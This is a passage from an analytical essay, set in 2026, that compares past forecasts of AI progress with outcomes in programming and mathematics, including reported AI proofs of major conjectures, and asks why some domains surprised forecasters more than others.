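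That is far below 80.9%, even though Fable 5.2 is much newer than any model the 2025 forecasts covered. The gap doesn't show how much the stricter grading matters, because the problems differ too, and designers of new benchmarks tend to choose problems that current models fail. But it does show that a forecaster who took 80.9% to mean that AI could do four-fifths of ordinary repair work would have been too optimistic.

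### The hardest contest problems

LiveCodeBench Pro tests contest programming. To prevent leaks, Zheng and colleagues collected its problems while contests were running, before anyone had posted solutions. The first version had 584 problems in three levels of difficulty, based on contestants' ratings. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve problems in the hard level.

In June 2025 Zheng and colleagues reported that every model they had tested scored zero on hard programming problems. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 53.5% of medium ones. Models did well on problems that called for known techniques and badly on those that depended on a single new observation. Allowing more attempts raised scores considerably, but the models still struggled with hard problems. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models performed well below the best human contestants.

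*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), published the same month, reported more favourable results. It compared models with the medal thresholds at past contests. Between them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini reached silver at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, and gold at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The problems were old, so the models might have trained on the answers.

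The ICPC finals in September 2025 removed this doubt because the problems were new. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. The 2016 survey had no milestone for such contests, so there is no long-range group forecast to compare with this result.

Two months later, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who was on the panel, had forecast 23% for the end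 of 2026, which was well above average.

These percentages come from only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. So the median expert had predicted that models would solve about one more problem in a year, and four more in five years.

With only 15 problems, luck can affect a score. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems has about a 16% chance of getting at least five right, but only about a 0.4% chance of getting at least eight right, or 53%. Luck matters more when many models take the test and only the best score counts, as on this question, but it is unlikely to explain a record of 53%.

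The panel also knew, or could have known, about the ICPC result. In the panel's defence, OpenAI had used an unreleased model in the contest, and many LiveCodeBench Pro problems are harder than those at the finals. A score near zero is also difficult to extrapolate from, because it doesn't show how close models are to solving the problems.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, which makes early gains look like slow progress. A better scale for forecasting is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

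### Ninety per cent of the code

The best-known forecast about programming was too optimistic. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the world was close to a point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant by September 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, but that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

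Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all the code that anyone produces, and a caption changed his "may" to "will". Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant or how to count it, and the answer makes a large difference:

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | AI's share in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Almost certainly far below 90% | Unknown |
| Code that Anthropic adds to its shared software | About 50% | Over 90% |
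| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Presumably over 90% |

The estimates for Anthropic in 2025 come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's employees. By then Amodei had told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that the prediction had failed even if it was only about Anthropic. It suggested reading his words as giving the prediction a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which gives the failure a surprisal of 1.5 bits.

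The figure for September 2026 comes from Anthropic's October securities filing, which reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made a stronger claim in January, that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). The filing is better evidence than a social media post because companies can face legal action over false statements to investors. But it covers only one month and doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. For Anthropic's own code, Amodei's forecast therefore came true no more than a year late.

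AI can write a large share of code without taking over the same share of the work. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900 lines of rarely used tools, Claude writes 90% of the code but the engineer does as much work as before. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at that point would be less than twice as productive. One reader found this hard to believe if the count included only code that Anthropic had accepted into its software.

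Amodei made a bolder forecast in January 2026, when he said that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering. That period ends in January 2027, and the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 is 49.1%, which suggests that this forecast will also be too early.

### Pace, breadth and attention

People who ignored the benchmarks had plenty to be surprised by, and inattention is the best explanation for the 2022 respondents' error about simple Python programs. It is a poor explanation for the LEAP forecasts, since the panel was answering a question about a named benchmark with public scores. Nor did a general belief in fast progress guarantee accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than everyone else. (They did slightly worse,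 though the difference could be chance.)

AI programming surprised forecasters mainly by how fast it improved, most of all on problems that AI could barely solve when they made their forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where models already had substantial scores, the forecast errors were small or had more to do with the test than with AI progress.

Few people made forecasts about the breadth of AI's programming skills, so there is less evidence that it surprised forecasters. The AI Digest survey provides a rough check. Respondents expected AI to be much better at repairing software than at breaking into it. They predicted that the best score on Cybench at the end of 2025 would be about 26 points below the best score on SWE-bench Verified, but it was one point above.

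## Competition and research mathematics, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters have made larger recorded errors about mathematics than about programming or any other field. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one with a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, but AI solved one in September 2026. AI also reached the top level in student competitions earlier than forecast, though by fewer years. On one benchmark of very hard problems, however, forecasters predicted the 2025 score almost exactly.

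### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs, so guessing an answer earns almost nothing.

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected bigger jumps, said at least 16%. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on about 8%. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered a similar question in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the probability of gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. The median expert expected gold in 2030,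 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of gold. They spent up to three days on a single problem, however, while contestants have nine hours for all six. Later forecasts were much closer. In early July 2025, a Metaculus question page from 2023 listed expected dates of January 2026 for a publicly available language model to win gold and June 2026 for an open-source system.

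Later that month, AI models solved five of the six problems (Fortune, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for its model.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least 16% | At most 2.6 bits |
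| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

This result surprised the superforecasters more than any of the XPT's three language benchmarks did. But both models won gold by the narrowest possible margin. If each had scored one point less, they would have won silver, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked sensible for at least another year. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano was right to give an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by 2025. The Metaculus dates were also reasonable, since neither laboratory had released its winning model to the public that July.

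### How models learned to solve hard problems

Minerva, the Google model that set the 2022 record on MATH, learned mostly by imitating human text. Developers train newer "reasoning" models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and a program grades the results. For each problem, the model writes several solutions. Solution i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, training then moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

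Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(solutionᵢ | θ)

where r̄ is the average reward and p is the probability that the model writes that solution. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, r̄ is 0.25, so each successful solution has a weight of +0.75 and each failure has a weight of −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write solutions like the successful ones. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it can sometimes solve.

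Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Models trained this way tend to write much longer solutions, because long solutions more often end in the right answer. In these solutions they try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

This method needs an answer that a program can check, such as a number, which a proof doesn't have. AlphaProof's developers solved this by having it write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. They rewarded it for each accepted proof. The 2025 Olympiad models wrote their proofs in ordinary language instead and finished within the contestants' time limit.

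### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of problems that a doctoral student might need several days to solve, with answers that a program can check. Forecasters made both a very good prediction and a very bad one about it. At the turn of 2025, the record was 2%, rising to 24% once OpenAI had announced o3. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey at that time predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the outcome as 40.7%.

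*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast a score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, the record had reached 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which AI had already beaten by the end of 2025.

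These scores almost certainly all cover the same problems. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI added the hardest, Tier 4, during 2025, after the AI Digest survey had closed. Murphy and colleagues define saturation as 90% on Tiers 1–3. Todd doesn't say which tiers his 94% refers to, but he compares it with his forecast for the LEAP panel, so it should not be read as a score on Tier 4.

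### Forecasts for research mathematics

The AI Impacts surveys provide the longest record of expectations about harder mathematics:

| Survey | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a North American university competition | 2051 |
| 2016 | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 |
| 2023 | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 |
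| 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |
| 2024 | Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |

The dates from the 2016 survey come from respondents who named a year. Grace and colleagues give pooled forecasts of about 2050 for the Putnam and 2060 for theorems.

AI reached the Putnam milestone about 25 years early. In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, where the top human score was 90. The problems were a year old, so the model could have seen some of them, but its successors have since solved previously unsolved problems.

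The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with $1 million for each solution. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. Surprisingly, the 2024 forecast is four years later than the 2023 forecast, although AI had nearly won Olympiad gold in between. The two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, so the delay may not be real, but there is no sign that the near-gold result brought the forecast date closer.

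The LEAP experts expected a solution much sooner, but they answered an easier question, in which the AI could either solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two forecasts puts the 50% point in about 2037. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, a surprisal of 3.8 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the median expert's 10%.

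Traders on Manifold were less surprised. In July 2025, they gave a 31% chance in the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* In a smaller market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, they gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. The two markets cover nearly the same event, so the gap between their prices is a reason not to take either too seriously. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would be what solves the next Millennium problem to be solved (isinlor, 2020).

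### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered this AI's most significant result so far. Claude settled a second famous question, the Jacobian conjecture, in July. By November AI had produced four results that were more important still:

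| Problem | Announced | What AI proved | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | Settled the Millennium problem about whether smooth fluid flows stay smooth | Written in Lean; prize unclaimed |
| Yang–Mills | 26 October | A quantum theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers exists in four dimensions | Half of a Millennium problem; accepted by five outside experts |
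| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | The hypothesis, and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions | Checked in Lean by several independent programs |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | No short calculation gives the permanent of a large matrix | Two proofs, both with Lean versions |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI announced its solution in September. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent. The computing cost an estimated $10 million or more, at least ten times the prize.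 OpenAI says it won't seek the prize, and nobody could have collected it yet because the Clay Institute requires publication and a two-year wait.

Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that one mathematician compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

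OpenAI proved that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The other half of the Millennium problem, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the committee that accepted the proof, also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a result about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is like the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but VP ≠ VNP means that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially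 with the size of the matrix. The proofs leave open P versus NP, the related Millennium problem of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

OpenAI also released hundreds of smaller results on 6 October. Williams (2026) counts 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, while Häggström (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. On 9 October, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, ran the headline "Cracks appear in OpenAI's wall of proofs", so either total may be too high.

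### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. If the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, the count of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Dirichlet L-functions are similar functions that describe more specific sets of primes, such as those ending in 7.

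Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. Proposed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong, so mathematicians would normally have needed months or years to accept one. Here they needed about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the four things they checked:

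1. The hypothesis is stated correctly. A perfect proof is worthless if someone has defined the zeta function wrongly. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own computers.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
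4. Every step is valid. Several programs by different developers checked the exported proof, in case one of them had a bug. Two of these checkers come with their own mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument.

Rubinstein ran his own tests in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Anthropic employees and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, and it passed the same kinds of check.

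People will take longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, which it does not prove. By contrast, people can read proofs in ordinary language but can't easily be sure they are correct. The organisers of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems, told Harvard FAS that one of their main findings was how hard AI solutions are to check.

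### How surprising was the Riemann proof?

Just before the announcement, the central Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so 2035 combines recent opinions with stale ones. People who were paying attention probably expected an earlier date, though he doubts it was anywhere near 2026. The nine-year error therefore probably overstates how wrong the active forecasters were.

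Other forecasts were also far off. About a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 as the date. Williams reports that superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, which gives the proof a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Claude was the most confident forecaster. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%, a surprisal of 11 bits, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later acknowledged that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that something had happened.

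In August, Anthropic had announced that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, had failed but had found a new partial result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been correct. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced the first result, to 16 November. A forecaster in August could not have known about that result, and the remaining advances took only 41 days.

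Some forecasters have since moved sharply the other way. Within a week, traders on a real-money market raised their estimate of the chance of an answer to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

### How much did people contribute?

The human contribution matters because the forecasting questions have different rules about it. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents on Navier–Stokes but did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic. Alpöge contributed much more to the Riemann proof. By his own account, he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He thought one of its suggestions was unexpected enough to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

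Both results clearly count as substantial assistance, which is all the LEAP question requires. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is much stricter, requiring that the AI work on its own and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, only seven months earlier than the forecast a year before. The Riemann proof probably fails the first condition, and journals are slow, so the question could stay open for some time after most people would say the event has happened.

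### Why forecasters expected a gap

Most forecasters thought AI would win competitions long before it did original research. In the 2016 survey, the median dates for the Putnam and for publishable theorems were 15 years apart. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected publishable theorems in 22 years. Grace and colleagues don't list the Putnam among the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, so the implied gap was still at least 12 years. If OpenAI's October results count as publishable theorems, the actual gap was about one year.

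This makes it possible to separate two errors:

| Survey | Total error for theorems | From competition-level ability arriving early | From overestimating the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 years | 26 years | 14 years |
| 2023 | 19 years | At most 8 years | At least 11 years |

In 2016, researchers mainly underestimated how soon AI would become good at competition problems. By 2023 they had corrected most of that error, and their main mistake was to think that research would take much longer. However, this comparison generously counts the survey's research milestone as met. The milestone requires AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them, and most of the 2026 results answered questions that people had asked.

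There were good reasons to expect a gap between competition problems and open problems. A competition problem already has a solution that a talented student could find in a few hours with known methods. An open problem may need a method that doesn't exist yet, and the conjecture may be false or impossible to prove. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure proving it requires new mathematics or an unknown connection between fields. Todd also expected a larger difference between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

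The evidence available in 2025 supported the same conclusion. When Thomas Bloom built a website listing Erdős's problems, he used ChatGPT to write the code, but help with the mathematics still seemed a distant possibility, according to Quanta Magazine. In the spring of 2025, researchers tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by rewriting programs, on 67 research problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. One of the researchers said an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said AI's mathematical abilities could remain uneven for a long time.

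Forecasters also expected a gap because reinforcement learning needs problems that a program can grade, and open problems have no answer key. But a model can solve open problems without training on them, and Lean can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. Forecasters could have known this, since AlphaProof was already learning from Lean in 2024. They would still have had to guess that skills learned on problems with known solutions would carry over to the hardest open ones.

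The gap has not entirely closed. A list of successes doesn't show how many problems AI tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems chosen in advance so that failures can be counted too. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as a test for decades. Some commentators replied that it must have been easier than mathematicians thought. That could be true, but the only measure of its difficulty beforehand was how long people had failed to solve it.

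### The record of the optimists

Few people predicted this progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an exception, for a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy". Marcus had also criticised an OpenAI employee in 2024 for suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky's 16% forecast for Olympiad gold by 2025 was closer than Christiano's 8%, but he still thought it was unlikely, at least before looking into it further.

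Optimistic forecasts about AI have been more accurate in mathematics than elsewhere. AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks public predictions about AI, had graded five by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures included forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. This is a very small sample, and the site chose the predictions for their prominence.

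Optimism about mathematics also has a much longer and worse record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996 an automatic prover proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Their forecast was 28 years too early if that theorem was important enough, or 58 years too early if the first to qualify was the unit distance result.

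## Why some domains surprised more than others

In 2016 AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry about 30 years before a program could match the best students in the Putnam competition. The program came first, and the robots are still too slow. Explaining errors like this means explaining the forecasts as well as the progress. If everyone had expected AI to prove famous theorems in 2026, the proofs would have been just as remarkable but not surprising. A property that makes a task easy for AI therefore explains a surprise only if forecasters overlooked that property or misjudged how much it mattered.

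### Twelve domains in one table

The table codes twelve domains by these rules:

- **Error** compares the outcome with a group's median or central forecast if there was one, and otherwise with dated forecasts by individuals.
- **Forecast record** is good if at least 20 people answered the same question in advance, fair if only a few individuals did, and poor if hardly anyone did.
- **Data** is large if developers could cheaply collect or generate millions of relevant examples.
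- **Benchmark trend** is "yes" if a public test had at least three years of comparable scores.
- **Vivid output** is "yes" if a stranger to the field would notice the advance just by looking or listening.
- **Automatic check** is "yes" if a program can grade a new output when nobody knows the answer, and "with answers" if people must first supply an answer or a set of tests.

| Domain | Error | Forecast record | Data | Benchmark trend | Vivid output | Automatic check |
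|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Up to 8 years early | Fair | Large | Yes | No | Yes |
| StarCraft II, Angry Birds | At least 2–3 years late | Good | Large | No | Partly | Yes |
| Speech transcription | 2–4 years early | Good | Large | Yes | Partly | With answers |
| Protein structure | 2–3 years early | Fair | Modest | Yes | No | With answers |
| Self-driving cars | Years late for most company leaders | Fair | Large | No | Yes | No |
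| Laundry folding | Almost 5 years late | Good | Small | No | Yes | No |
| Exam questions (MATH) | About 3 years early | Good | Large | No, too new | No | With answers |
| Essays and open questions | Up to 10 years early | Good | Large | No | Yes | No |
| Image generation | Unknown | Poor | Large | Specialist measures only | Yes | No |
| Programming | Mostly 3–5 years early | Good | Large | No, too new | No | With answers |
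| Competition mathematics | 5–25 years early | Good | Large | No, too new | No | Yes, in Lean |
| Research mathematics | 19–40 years early | Good | Large for practice problems | No | No | Yes, in Lean |

Many of these entries are judgements that readers could dispute. For example, most people understand that a Go champion lost, even though they can't follow the moves.

Twelve hand-coded cases can suggest an explanation but can't prove one. Three of the twelve arrived late, and there are 220 ways to choose three domains out of twelve, so a trait that exactly three domains share has a 1 in 220 chance of matching the late ones by accident. But someone could try many traits, and with fifty such traits, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 20%. The cases also aren't independent, because exams, essays, programming and both kinds of mathematics all depend on language models, so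 these five early arrivals are partly the same event.

Counting errors in years also exaggerates the differences. A milestone that forecasters place ten years away can be at most ten years early, while one they place 50 years away can be almost 50 years early. Dividing the actual wait by the expected wait removes this effect:

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
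|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | About 10 years | 0.2 |
| Putnam competition | 35 years | 9.5 years | 0.3 |
| Simple Python programs | 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 |
| Transcription of accented speech | 10 years | 6 years | 0.6 |
| Laundry folding | 5.5 years | Over 10 years so far | At least 1.9 |

Mathematics still has the largest early errors by this measure, but the gap is much smaller than when errors are measured in years. In years, the error for theorems was eight times the error for Python.

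### Data, benchmarks and vividness

The amount of available data doesn't seem to explain why AI improved faster than expected in some domains. Carmakers were recording ordinary traffic on a huge scale by 2015, yet driving was not an early success. They probably lacked the right data, since ordinary traffic contains few of the situations that cause trouble. But this makes the data explanation hard to use in advance, because nobody could count examples of situations that nobody had thought of. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, came early, although it learned from a fairly small, slowly growing archive of protein structures.

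The practice a system can generate for itself seems to matter more than what people have already recorded. It helps explain why Go, robot running and competition mathematics came early, and its absence helps explain why laundry did not. StarCraft II and Angry Birds came late despite unlimited practice, so such practice appears to help a great deal but not to be enough on its own.

A public benchmark should reduce surprise because anyone can look up the scores, and this apparently happened with Switchboard. CASP and MATH were also public, but CASP's trend reflected ordinary entrants rather than DeepMind, and MATH was too new to have a trend.

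A low starting score may be a better sign that forecasters will underestimate progress than the absence of a benchmark. Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH when the record was 6.9%. They also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models had each solved one of the 15 hard problems. Forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath's 2025 score, where AI had already made substantial progress. But forecasts were 10 points too low for MMLU, which started at 44%, and 20 points too low for Cybench, which started at 35%.

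How vivid a capability is seems to affect who is surprised more than how wrong the forecasts are. DALL-E 2 astonished the public, but almost no forecasting error was recorded for it. Forecasts for research mathematics were wrong by decades, in a domain where hardly anyone can read the 17 million lines of Lean code. Manifold already had a forecast for an AI film when Sora appeared, and the probability rose only from about 30% to 40%. But vividness may also have shaped the record, because people tend to write forecasting questions after a striking demonstration and may therefore miss the biggest jump. Image generation might have a large error in the table if someone had asked about it in 2019.

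### Answers that a program can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with the observation that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. A new diet is the reverse, since anyone can propose one in a sentence and testing it takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its results can be checked. He lists five properties that help:

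1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The check closely tracks real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. A quick and accurate check lets a model make many attempts and learn from each batch. People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues similarly that whether results can be verified is now the best predictor of what AI will learn to do, because it determines how much a system can practise.

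This fits the two ends of the table well. Progress in mathematics came furthest ahead of forecasts, and Lean can check a proof of a theorem nobody has proved before. Shirt-folding robots and self-driving cars both came later than forecast, and no program can quickly tell whether a shirt has been folded neatly or whether a car would be safe in a situation it has never met.

Automatic scoring explains the cases in the middle less well. A program can score a predicted protein shape only after a laboratory has found the real one, and AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from shapes that laboratories had already found. In 2022 no program could reliably tell whether the fox in a picture was wearing lipstick, or whether a history essay was any good. Yet image generators improved very quickly, and AI reached the essay milestone two years earlier than the 2022 forecast. AI reached the StarCraft II and Angry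 Birds milestones late, even though programs can score both games perfectly.

MATH gives the explanation little support, even though a program can check its answers. Google's Minerva learned by imitating text, and its majority vote chose the most common answer without checking whether it was right. In 2022, automatic checking helped researchers measure progress on MATH but had little to do with how Google achieved it.

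Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that tests without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because scores on easy-to-check benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. Four domains in the table have neither an automatic check nor a standard benchmark whose trend outsiders followed. Essays and images improved quickly, while driving and laundry disappointed forecasters, so together these cases aren't evidence for or against his law.

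Developers' choices matter even when the work in two domains is equally easy to check. Programs can grade both code and mathematics, but Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Most generations of Claude have been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general ability would suggest.

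Forecasters had also heard a version of this argument in 2013, when the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would do best at tasks whose "criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes this as a failed forecast, because Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write a rule for every contingency. Clear criteria turned out to matter instead because they let a model learn by practising. A forecaster could therefore have known which tasks were easy to check without realising that models would learn them more easily.

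### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox offers a different account of which tasks are easy for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that programmers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but would find it difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find mathematics hard because evolution hasn't made them good at it, so even a fairly simple machine might overtake them.

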